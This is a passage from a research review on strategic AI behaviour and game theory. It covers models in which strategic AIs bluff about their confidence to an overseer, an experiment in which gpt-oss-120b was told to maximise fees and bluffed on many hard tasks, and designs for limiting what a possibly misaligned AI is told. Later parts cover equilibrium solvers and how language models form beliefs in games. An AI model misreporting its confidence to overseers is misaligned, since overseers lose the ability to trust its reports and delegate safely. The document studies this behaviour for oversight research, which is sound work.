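| Truthful reports | High | 50% / 80% | 50% / 80% |
| Always high | High | 33% / 60% | 13% / 36% |
| Low if easy, high if hard | Low | 50% / 50% | 85% / 29% |

In the first case, the AI reports high confidence only when the task is easy, so a failure is just bad luck. In the second, the AI may have been bluffing, so a failure is evidence against both its honesty and its ability. In the third, a failure is evidence against its ability but in favour of its honesty, since an honest AI reports low confidence only when the task is hard.

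### Why strategic AIs do not report honestly

If the overseer expected truthful reports, it would delegate after every high report and excuse any failure. A strategic AI with a hard task could then bluff with a high report, collect the fee and keep its reputation. In the example, the overseer's probability that the AI is able would also rise to 80 per cent after a high report and fall to 20 per cent after a low one, which is too low for the overseer to delegate in the second round. The AI would earn both fees by bluffing and neither by being honest, so honest reporting by strategic AIs is not an equilibrium.

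In the last round, strategic AIs have no reputation left to protect, so they report high confidence on every task if this is what gets them the work. The overseer can still gain by delegating after a high report, because honest AIs continue to turn down hard tasks. It is worth doing if

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{easy})}{\Pr(\text{strategic and hard})}\ge 1.8.$$

With the initial beliefs in the example, this ratio is 0.5/0.25, or 2, so the overseer would delegate.

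The result depends on the AI receiving its fee whether or not it succeeds. Suppose the overseer could commit to fining the AI 0.3 for each failure. In the last round, the AI would then earn $0.1-0.85\times0.3=-0.155$ on average from bluffing on a hard task and $0.1-0.15\times0.3=0.055$ from truthfully reporting an easy one, so honest reporting would be its best choice.

### How secure is the AI's reputation?

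In the first round, the AI weighs the present fee against the next one, putting weight $\delta$ on the present fee and $1-\delta$ on the next. Arghal and colleagues distinguish three regions according to what would happen to the overseer's trust if strategic AIs always bluffed. The table describes equilibria in which the overseer delegates only after a high report.

| Region | Effect of delegation on trust | How often a strategic AI bluffs |
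|---|---|---|
| Robust | Trust survives even a failure | Always |
| Fragile | Trust survives a success but not a failure | Always if $\delta$ is above 0.46, otherwise sometimes |
| Exposed | Trust is lost whatever the outcome | Always if $\delta$ is above 0.5, otherwise sometimes |

If the overseer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is able, the fragile region is where the chance that it is honest is between about 44 and 88 per cent, and the robust region lies above that. Below 44 per cent, the overseer would not delegate to an AI if strategic AIs always bluffed. The exposed region is a thin strip where the AI is probably honest but almost certainly not able.

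The threshold of 0.46 comes from comparing a low report with a bluff. If all strategic AIs bluff, a low report proves that the AI is honest and secures the next fee. A bluff earns the present fee, but with probability 0.85 it fails and the AI loses the next one. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile if $\delta>0.85(1-\delta)$.

A more patient AI in the fragile region cannot always bluff, because it would lose too much from failures. It cannot stop bluffing either, because the overseer would then excuse failures. With the 50 per cent beliefs from the example, it bluffs on about 65 per cent of hard tasks, so about three-quarters of low reports come from honest AIs. This evidence of honesty offsets what a low report reveals about ability just enough to leave the overseer indifferent about delegating in the next round. The overseer then delegates just often enough to make the AI indifferent about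 bluffing. Making the AI still more patient changes how often the overseer delegates, but not how often the AI bluffs.

### When an AI hides an easy task

A strategic AI may also under-report, claiming low confidence on an easy task. This benefits the AI only if the overseer thinks low reports are at least as good a sign as high ones. Honest AIs make the overseer less likely to think so, because they report high confidence on every easy task. Arghal and colleagues show that strategic AIs can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest ones, so under-reporting requires the probability that an AI is honest to be below 1/2.

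In one example with different success rates, 95 per cent of AIs are strategic and 89 per cent of tasks are easy. Strategic AIs report low confidence on every easy task and on about 94 per cent of hard ones. Tasks reported with low confidence would succeed 73.4 per cent of the time, and those reported with high confidence 72.5 per cent, exactly the overseer's threshold for delegating. The overseer delegates after every low-confidence report but after only one in five high-confidence reports, so an AI with an easy task does better by reporting low confidence.

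### What the results assume

Arghal and colleagues use a version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but off-path beliefs do not affect their results. Honest AIs send both reports and sometimes fail after either, so every combination of report and outcome has positive probability. The game still has several equilibria because the overseer is sometimes indifferent, and because it may refuse to delegate when it expects uninformative reports. The intuitive criterion and similar refinements cannot rule out any of these equilibria.

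The paper therefore adds its own restrictions. Players use Markov strategies, which depend on the past only through the overseer's current beliefs about the AI. Play in the last round must be efficient, meaning that no other equilibrium of that round would be strictly better for both sides. The paper also assumes that able and less able AIs follow the same reporting strategy, and that the overseer never delegates just to learn more about the AI.

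Dropping the Markov restriction might add other equilibria, but strategic AIs would still not report honestly. The efficiency restriction matters more, because without it honest reporting is possible in the first round. Suppose the AI values both fees equally, and the overseer refuses to delegate in the second round after a high report but remains willing after a low one. The AI then earns one fee either way, so it gains nothing by lying. Arghal and colleagues give a numerical example in which this is an equilibrium, even though both sides would do better if the overseer kept delegating. The efficiency restriction rules out such refusals. In the last round, honest reporting is impossible even without either restriction.

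### How a language model played

To see how a language model would report, Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the AI's place. They told the model that it was strategic and able, gave it the rules and the overseer's beliefs, and asked it to maximise its fees. They also told it the true success rate of each task, so a false report could not come from misjudging its own ability. Before choosing a report, the model had to state the payoff it expected in each round from either report. They tested 100 situations, combining 25 pairs of beliefs with four values of $\delta$, and the model chose 20 times for each kind of task in each situation.

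The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of hard tasks and 98 per cent of easy ones. The next table compares its bluffing rate with the equilibrium rate (in brackets) for the 16 pairs of beliefs for which theory predicts the overseer would delegate.

| Region | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=0.25$ | $\delta=0.45$ | $\delta=0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
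| Fragile | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |

At the highest value of $\delta$, theory predicts bluffing every time in both regions, but the model bluffed 71.6 per cent of the time on average. It also bluffed more at that value than at lower ones in the robust region, where $\delta$ should make no difference.

The model bluffed less than predicted largely because it underestimated how much the overseer would trust it, which is no reason to think it had scruples. Its stated payoffs implied a 67.8 per cent chance that the overseer would delegate after a high report, in situations where the overseer was certain to. In the robust region, it expected only 44 per cent of the next fee, though that fee was also certain. Its choices were mostly consistent with these expectations. When its stated payoffs favoured one report, it chose that report 95 per cent of the time.

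The rate of 56 per cent means little by itself, because it ranged from 56 to 86 per cent across five versions of the prompt. The experiment told one model to play a strategic role, so it does not measure how often models misreport their confidence when they are not asked to maximise fees.

A second test used real mathematics questions, so the model had to judge its own chances. When asked plainly, it reported an average confidence of 82 per cent and answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly. In the game, its confidence rose to 86 per cent and its accuracy fell to 67 per cent, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Its reports also became less informative, as the difference between its average confidence on right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 to 13.9 percentage points.

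### What misreporting costs the overseer

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much an overseer would lose by taking the measured reports at face value. Averaged over all the situations, the overseer would lose 68 per cent of the gain from delegating to an AI that always reports honestly. The calculation assumes that strategic AIs always bluff in the second round, which the experiment did not test.

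An overseer who knew how strategic AIs report could discount their reports and avoid about 20 of the 68 percentage points of loss. The other 48 or so (71 per cent) come from information that the reports no longer contain. If an AI reports high confidence on both easy and hard tasks, the overseer cannot tell which are which, however well it understands the AI's incentives.

Scepticism can also harm an overseer who misjudges the AI's ability. If all the AIs were strategic, an overseer who believed every report would be worse off than with no AI unless at least 64 per cent of them were able. But if more than 73 per cent were able, this trusting overseer would do better than one who knew how the AIs report but had the wrong beliefs about their honesty and ability, because the second overseer would turn down too many AIs that were worth using.

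### Limiting what the AI is told

An overseer can also limit the harm from false reports without knowing whether the AI is honest. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who chooses which facts about patients to show an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. The AI reports how those facts relate to the need for a treatment, and the designer treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half of the patients need it. The designer's payoff is the share of the population treated correctly minus the share treated by mistake. The designer also knows how many patients need treatment overall, so the AI's report has to match that number.

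Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the designer shows the AI an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4. A misaligned AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment but two-thirds of the larger group do. This also matches the overall rate of 40 per cent, so the designer cannot detect the lie, treats the larger group and gets −0.6.

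The designer can reduce this risk by showing the AI an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20 per cent of patients. The AI can then persuade the designer to treat that group but not the others. To justify treating the others, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which would put the total above 40 per cent. The best and worst payoffs with this attribute are about 0.2 and −0.2, whereas both are 0 if the designer shows the AI nothing.

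The best option depends on the weight the designer puts on the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that this weight can represent the probability that the AI is misaligned. In the example, the designer should use the 40 per cent attribute if the weight is below 1/3, use the smaller one if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and show the AI nothing if it is above 1/2. The same method can enforce a fixed limit on harm. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10 per cent, the attributes should single out no more than 10 per cent of patients.

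This designer guards against a misaligned AI by deciding in advance how many patients any report can affect, rather than by asking which type of AI would send a given report, as the overseer in the Confidence Game does. This limit also means that an aligned AI can help fewer patients. A designer could combine the two approaches by giving the AI little information at first and more as its record improved. But a misaligned AI would then have a reason to give good advice until the designer trusted it with more patients. Fudenberg and Liang model a single decision and leave repeated interaction to future work.

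## Can artificial players compute these equilibria and act on their beliefs?

The players in the models so far already know their equilibrium strategies, but real players have to find them. A specialised program can solve a game from its rules, as the best poker programs do, while a language model can read the rules and choose a move. Neither method guarantees sensible play after an unexpected event.

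### Why game solvers can play badly off path

Many programs for games with hidden information use counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself many times, starting with random moves. At each information set, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more each move would have earned than the strategy it was using. In the next round, it chooses moves in proportion to their positive regrets. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

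After $T$ rounds, the regret for move $m$ at information set $H$ is

$$R^T(H,m)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w^t(H)\,\big[v^t(H,m)-v^t(H)\big].$$

Here $v^t(H,m)$ is the player's expected payoff from $H$ onward after making move $m$, and $v^t(H)$ is its expected payoff from $H$ onward under its current strategy. The weight $w^t(H)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent's moves allow play to reach $H$. If the opponent stops making the move that leads to $H$, the weight falls to zero and the regrets at $H$ stop changing.

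Suppose an intruder can leave, for a payoff of 0, or attack a defender. The defender can block an attack, which gains the defender 1, or set a trap. The intruder can then walk into the trap, which gains the defender 10, or go round it, which gains the defender 0.5. The intruder loses whatever the defender gains. A sensible intruder would go round the trap, so the defender should block.

In the first round, the program moves at random, and a trap is worth 5.25 to the defender on average, so the defender plans to set traps from the second round on. But by then the intruder has learned to go round traps and also not to attack. Because the intruder doesn't attack, the defender's regrets get zero weight and are never updated to reflect that a trap is now worth only 0.5. The program settles on a Nash equilibrium in which the defender would respond wrongly to an attack. In a common variant that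 updates the players in turn, the intruder would stop attacking before the defender's first update, and the defender would go on choosing at random.

Exploitability, the usual measure of a solver's accuracy, does not detect this problem. It measures how much a perfect opponent could gain against the strategy, and a perfect intruder would never attack. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) solved small versions of two games, Goofspiel and Dark Hex, with a fast variant called CFR+. Their solutions had an exploitability of at most 0.00012 per cent of the largest payoff, yet at every off-path position they scored in these games, the solution chose among its moves at random.

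Forced trembles fix this. If the intruder must attack at least 1 per cent of the time, the defender's regret for blocking rises by $0.01\times0.5=0.005$ per round. It was about −1.06 after the first round, so the defender starts blocking after about 200 more rounds. With a tremble of 0.1 per cent, this would take about 2,000 rounds. Smaller trembles bring the result closer to a perfect equilibrium but slow down learning. Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm adapted counterfactual regret minimisation to such minimum probabilities in 2017.

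The trembles must be present while the program is learning. Kingston and colleagues added a small tremble to their finished CFR+ strategies. This makes every position reachable but, as they point out, does not produce a perfect equilibrium, and the defender in the example would still set traps.

### How hard are refined equilibria to find?

In theory, finding a refined equilibrium is about as hard as finding any Nash equilibrium. This holds for sequential equilibrium, Selten's perfect equilibrium and quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for others' future mistakes but not their own. For two-player zero-sum games, algorithms can find all three in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Sørensen showed this for quasi-perfect equilibrium in 2010, and Farina and Nicola Gatti for perfect equilibrium in 2017. Either result also covers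 sequential equilibrium, which is less demanding.

If two players' interests are not strictly opposed, all three problems are complete for the complexity class PPAD, as is finding a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, even a Nash equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, so an algorithm can only approximate it. Kousha Etessami proved in 2014 that approximating any of the three refinements is as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium.

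Checking an equilibrium can be harder than finding one. Miltersen, Sørensen and Kristoffer Hansen proved in 2010 that, with three players, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given Nash equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, even if no player randomises. They proved similar results for quasi-perfect equilibrium and for deciding whether given strategies are part of a sequential equilibrium. An algorithm searching for any refined equilibrium can choose convenient trembles, but one checking a particular equilibrium has to find trembles that lead to it or show that none do.

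Few methods compute sequential equilibria directly. One by Theodore Turocy follows a path of approximate solutions in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. If move $m$ has expected payoff $U(m)$, a player chooses it with probability

$$\Pr(m)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(m)}}{\sum_{m'}e^{\lambda U(m')}}.$$

One method computes a sequential equilibrium using logit quantal responses, in which $\lambda$ sets how strongly players favor moves with higher expected payoffs. When $\lambda=0$, all moves are equally likely, so the starting point is known. The method then raises $\lambda$ in small steps and adjusts the solution each time. Every move has a positive probability at each finite $\lambda$, so Bayes' rule always determines the beliefs, and the limit as $\lambda$ goes to infinity is a sequential equilibrium.

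Cao and Dang (2025) warn in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* that this method can have trouble reaching the desired accuracy. One likely reason is that the probabilities of mistakes become extremely small. If $\lambda=100$ and one move is worth 1 less than another, the worse move is about $4\times10^{-44}$ times as likely as the better one, and off-path beliefs depend on ratios of such numbers.

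Cao and Dang define approximate equilibria with two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. As $\varepsilon$ and then $\gamma$ go to zero, the limit is a sequential equilibrium. Optimality has to hold only at one information set at a time, so the conditions become a system of polynomial equations. In small games, one can use these equations to find every sequential equilibrium by hand. For larger games, Cao and Dang add an entropy term to the payoffs, so that each player's problem has a single best answer at every information set, and then follow a smooth path of solutions. They implemented the method in MATLAB and present numerical experiments as evidence of its efficiency.

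### Measuring beliefs and actions separately

Language models do not run any of these algorithms unless someone gives them the tools. To find out where their play goes wrong, Kingston and colleagues scored the models' beliefs separately from their actions. They tested Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Mistral-Nemo, which have 12 to 14 billion parameters and do not reason at length before answering. The models played five zero-sum games, including two simple forms of poker, against four opponents: a program that always bets, one trained by self-play, the CFR+ solution, and a program designed to respond optimally to its beliefs. The models made about 1.2 million decisions in the main runs.

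At each decision, the researchers first asked the model for a move. In a separate query that did not show the move, they asked for the probabilities of what the opponent might be hiding. They compared this stated belief $\hat b$ with the equilibrium posterior $\mu$, which follows from Bayes' rule if the opponent plays the CFR+ strategy. The error is the total variation distance,

$$\tfrac12\sum_x|\hat b(x)-\mu(x)|,$$

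or the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two beliefs equal.

In Kuhn poker, for example, two players each get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. In equilibrium, if the first player bluffs at all, they bet with a king three times as often as with a jack, and never with a queen. A second player who holds the queen and sees a bet should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the first player has the king from 1/2 to 3/4. A player who stayed at 1/2 would have an error of 0.25.

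The table gives the results when the models had no memory of earlier hands and always gave their most likely reply.

| Measure | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the stated belief | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Error of always stating equal probabilities | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Error of never updating the first belief | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| Probability of a best response to the stated belief | 0.528 | 0.390 | 0.431 |
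| Same, for random moves | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.375 |

The models did worse than a player who never updates, but this comparison favours that player because it holds the correct belief at its first decision in each hand and so makes no error there. That belief may already take account of a move by the opponent. At later decisions, the models' errors ranged from 0.420 to 0.428, and the errors of the player who never updates ranged from 0.417 to 0.491. The models therefore seem to have learned little from the opponent's later moves and to have misjudged the probabilities at the start.

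The models' actions followed their stated beliefs only loosely. In games where a model's moves depended on what it saw, Qwen and Mistral chose a best response 19 and 17 percentage points more often than random play would, and OLMo 4 points less often. OLMo often made the same move whatever it saw, including throughout Kuhn poker. It stopped doing this in Kuhn poker when the researchers allowed a little randomness in its replies, but the scores for beliefs and for actions given beliefs hardly changed.

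Differences between the questions may explain part of the mismatch. The query about beliefs included an instruction to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, but the query about moves included no description of the opponent. A model could have been consistent within each query and still appear inconsistent across the two.

The equilibrium posterior is also the wrong standard against some opponents. If the opponent bets with every card, a bet reveals nothing, so a player with the queen should keep its belief at 1/2, but the scoring would count that as an error of 0.25. This matters most when the models can remember earlier hands and learn how the opponent plays. With a summary and a record of recent hands, the stated beliefs of all three models moved further from the equilibrium posterior, but the scores do not show whether those beliefs became more accurate.

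### Play at off-path positions

To test how the model plays after a surprise, Kingston and colleagues opened each hand with scripted moves that the CFR+ solution almost never makes, then had the model continue. They measured the distance between its move probabilities and those of the CFR+ solution, and compared this with the distance for random play. They left out Goofspiel and Dark Hex, where the solution itself moved at random.

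| Game | Random play | Closer to the solution than random | Further away than random | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.381 | OLMo (0.321) | Mistral (0.516) | Qwen |
| Leduc poker | 0.452 | None | OLMo (0.542) | Qwen, Mistral |
| Liar's Dice | 0.557 | Qwen (0.107), Mistral (0.158) | OLMo (0.860) | None |

Three of the nine results were better than random, three were worse and three were unclear. No model was better than random in all three games.

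These scores do not directly measure sequential rationality. In the three remaining games, CFR+ was no more guaranteed to find good off-path moves than in the intruder example, so a model could be far from the CFR+ solution and still play well. Distance from that solution is also a poor measure of how much value a move loses. In the main runs, the chosen move's value was within 0.01 of the best move's in 80 per cent of decisions in Kuhn poker and 87 per cent in Leduc poker, but only 56 per cent in Liar's Dice.

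A game like the launch game would give a cleaner test, because consistency allows only one belief after a surprise launch and that belief has only one best response, so researchers could score a model's answer without a solver.

### Information that models hold but do not use

A model might contain a better estimate of the situation than the one it outputs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such estimates inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a hidden fact about the game from the numbers inside the model just before it moves. They call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief.

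In their main game, the model and an opponent choose between A and B for up to 30 rounds, and the model has to infer the fixed probability that the opponent chooses A. The researchers also used a larger version of Kuhn poker and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player has to hide that they do not know a secret word. Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

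The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes learned from many games with known answers and the models had to answer without such training. The researchers therefore trained an equally simple formula directly on the information in the prompt. It did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type. The probes did much better, so the models must have done some of the computation. But the formula was almost as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which requires little more than counting.

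In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to the model's estimated internal belief would have earned more than the model's own strategy. This percentage doesn't measure how much more. If the better move is worth 6 and the other 4, a model that chooses the better one 90 per cent of the time earns 5.8 on average, and the game still counts as one it could have improved. But the losses were also substantial. Llama achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its internal belief would have secured 96 per cent of the rest.

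Some of this loss came from a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but it was much less reliable when the best response was B. Listing B first did not remove the bias. Including the model's internal belief in the prompt reduced the bias but did not consistently raise the model's payoffs across the games.

Sobotka and colleagues also changed the internal belief directly, by adding the direction found by the probe to the model's activations. In about 70 per cent of trials of the main game, this moved the model's choice towards the one it would make if the new belief were true, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The internal belief therefore has a weak effect on the model's choices.

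A model can act well without an accurate belief about its opponent's type. The probes were least accurate in the version where the models had to infer the type from two possible sets of payoffs. Yet in that version Llama chose the best response to the true type 94 per cent of the time, more often than in versions where its internal belief was more accurate. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type.

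### Updating weakens over time

With two types, $z$ and $z'$, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. Let $o_t$ be the probability of $z$ divided by the probability of $z'$ after round $t$. If type $z$ makes the observed move $a$ with probability $\pi_z(a)$, the odds should change by the factor

$$\frac{o_t}{o_{t-1}}=\frac{\pi_z(a)}{\pi_{z'}(a)}.$$

In one of Sobotka and colleagues' prompts, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each observed A should therefore multiply the odds that the player is the second type by 2.25. If the two types start out equally likely, the probability of the second should rise to 69 per cent after one A and 84 per cent after two.

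Sobotka and colleagues compared the logarithm of the actual change in the odds with the logarithm of the change that Bayes' rule requires. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between the two logarithms fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the main game and by the third turn in the other two games. The models' stated beliefs also became less Bayesian.

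Cursed players also underreact, but by the same proportion each time, whereas here the underreaction grew as the game went on. Part of this growth may come from the measure, since a model that avoids extreme probabilities will show smaller and smaller changes in log odds as evidence accumulates, even if it is nearly certain of the right answer.

### Do agents that learn reach equilibrium?

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, is more optimistic. The main theorem is that when players repeat a game indefinitely and see each other's moves, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, under two main conditions. First, each agent's predictions must become accurate along the path that play takes, which Bayesian updating ensures if the agent's prior does not rule out what happens. Second, each agent must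 eventually respond almost optimally to its beliefs on that path.

The theorem does not require agents to choose the exact best response every time. Kang models a language model as an agent that picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, according to its current beliefs, and responds optimally to that hypothesis. With payoffs between 0 and 1, and probabilities $p_1,p_2,\ldots$ for the hypotheses, the expected loss compared with the best response to the whole belief is at most

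$$1-\sum_k p_k^2.$$

For two hypotheses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this bound is 0.18. With probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02, and the loss disappears as the agent becomes certain.

Sobotka and colleagues' results cast doubt on both conditions. Their models updated less as the game went on and often failed to act on what they had learned. An agent that updates slowly can still find the truth. If it always moved half as far as Bayes' rule requires, it would need about twice as many observations. But if it moves a smaller and smaller fraction of the required distance, and that fraction shrinks fast enough, it will never become confident, however much evidence it sees.

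Kang also tested the idea on Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games and reports that the results confirmed the theory. In the experiment, the model chose from a short list of possible opponent strategies. A procedure then simulated the agent's options against the chosen strategy and selected the option with the highest payoff. The result supports building agents with a separate planning step, but the experiment bypasses the step from belief to action, where Sobotka and colleagues' models failed.

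The theorem also excludes an important class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors, where players have to randomise. More importantly for sequential rationality, it covers only the path that play actually takes. Agents may keep false beliefs about what would happen off that path, as in self-confirming equilibrium. In the disclosure game, the outcome in which both types of AI idle is a Nash equilibrium, so coming close to Nash play does not rule out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

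### How far do the findings apply to stronger models?

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that need no access to a model's internal states on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost all cases and mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Their updating still weakened over time, but more slowly.

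The researchers compared payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without such reasoning. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5 per cent of games with two actions and 28.1 per cent of games with three. The gap between belief and action was therefore small in two-action games but larger when there was a third action. These figures are not directly comparable with the 95 per cent for the open models, which refers to internal beliefs.

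Written reasoning probably helps because the model can use a belief it has written down. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote down its estimate of the opponent's strategy before choosing. In the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b nearly always acted on the payoffs it had just stated.

Better reasoning does not have to produce equilibrium play, as a signalling game in Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrates. Each player gets a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player can challenge the other's claim, which earns 4 points if it was a bluff and costs 2 if it was true. In one equilibrium, players with a 1 claim 5 or 6, those with a 2 claim 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A claim of 5 is then a bluff with probability

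$$\frac{1/12}{1/12+1/6}=\frac13,$$

so a challenge has an expected payoff of $\frac13\times4-\frac23\times2=0$, and the opponent is indifferent about challenging.

In this equilibrium, players with a 3 or less bluff two-thirds of the time. The seven models in the study bluffed between 11 and 73 per cent of the time. Assigning each model its own constant bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response the researchers tried. For every model they could test, they rejected the equilibrium's predictions of how bluffing depends on the player's number.

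A model's overall bluffing rate can also match the equilibrium rate by coincidence. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the same game without changing its payoffs, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 per cent to between 65 and 67 per cent, almost exactly the equilibrium rate, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's apparent equilibrium play therefore depended on the wording.

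Experimental errors can be as large as the effects being measured. An earlier version of the same study incorrectly gave an equilibrium bluffing rate of 34 per cent because it analysed different payoffs from those in the game the models had played. It also cut off long answers, and its software replaced the blanks with fixed moves, which invalidated its profile of one model, Kimi K2.

The error rates for small models therefore should not be applied to the strongest models of late 2026, which are also newer than any that Sobotka and colleagues tested. The tendency to update less as evidence accumulates is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in every model they tested for it, although more weakly in those that reasoned. Among these studies, only Kingston and colleagues directly measured play after a move that equilibrium rules out. They tested three small models and compared them with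 a solver that was unreliable at such positions.
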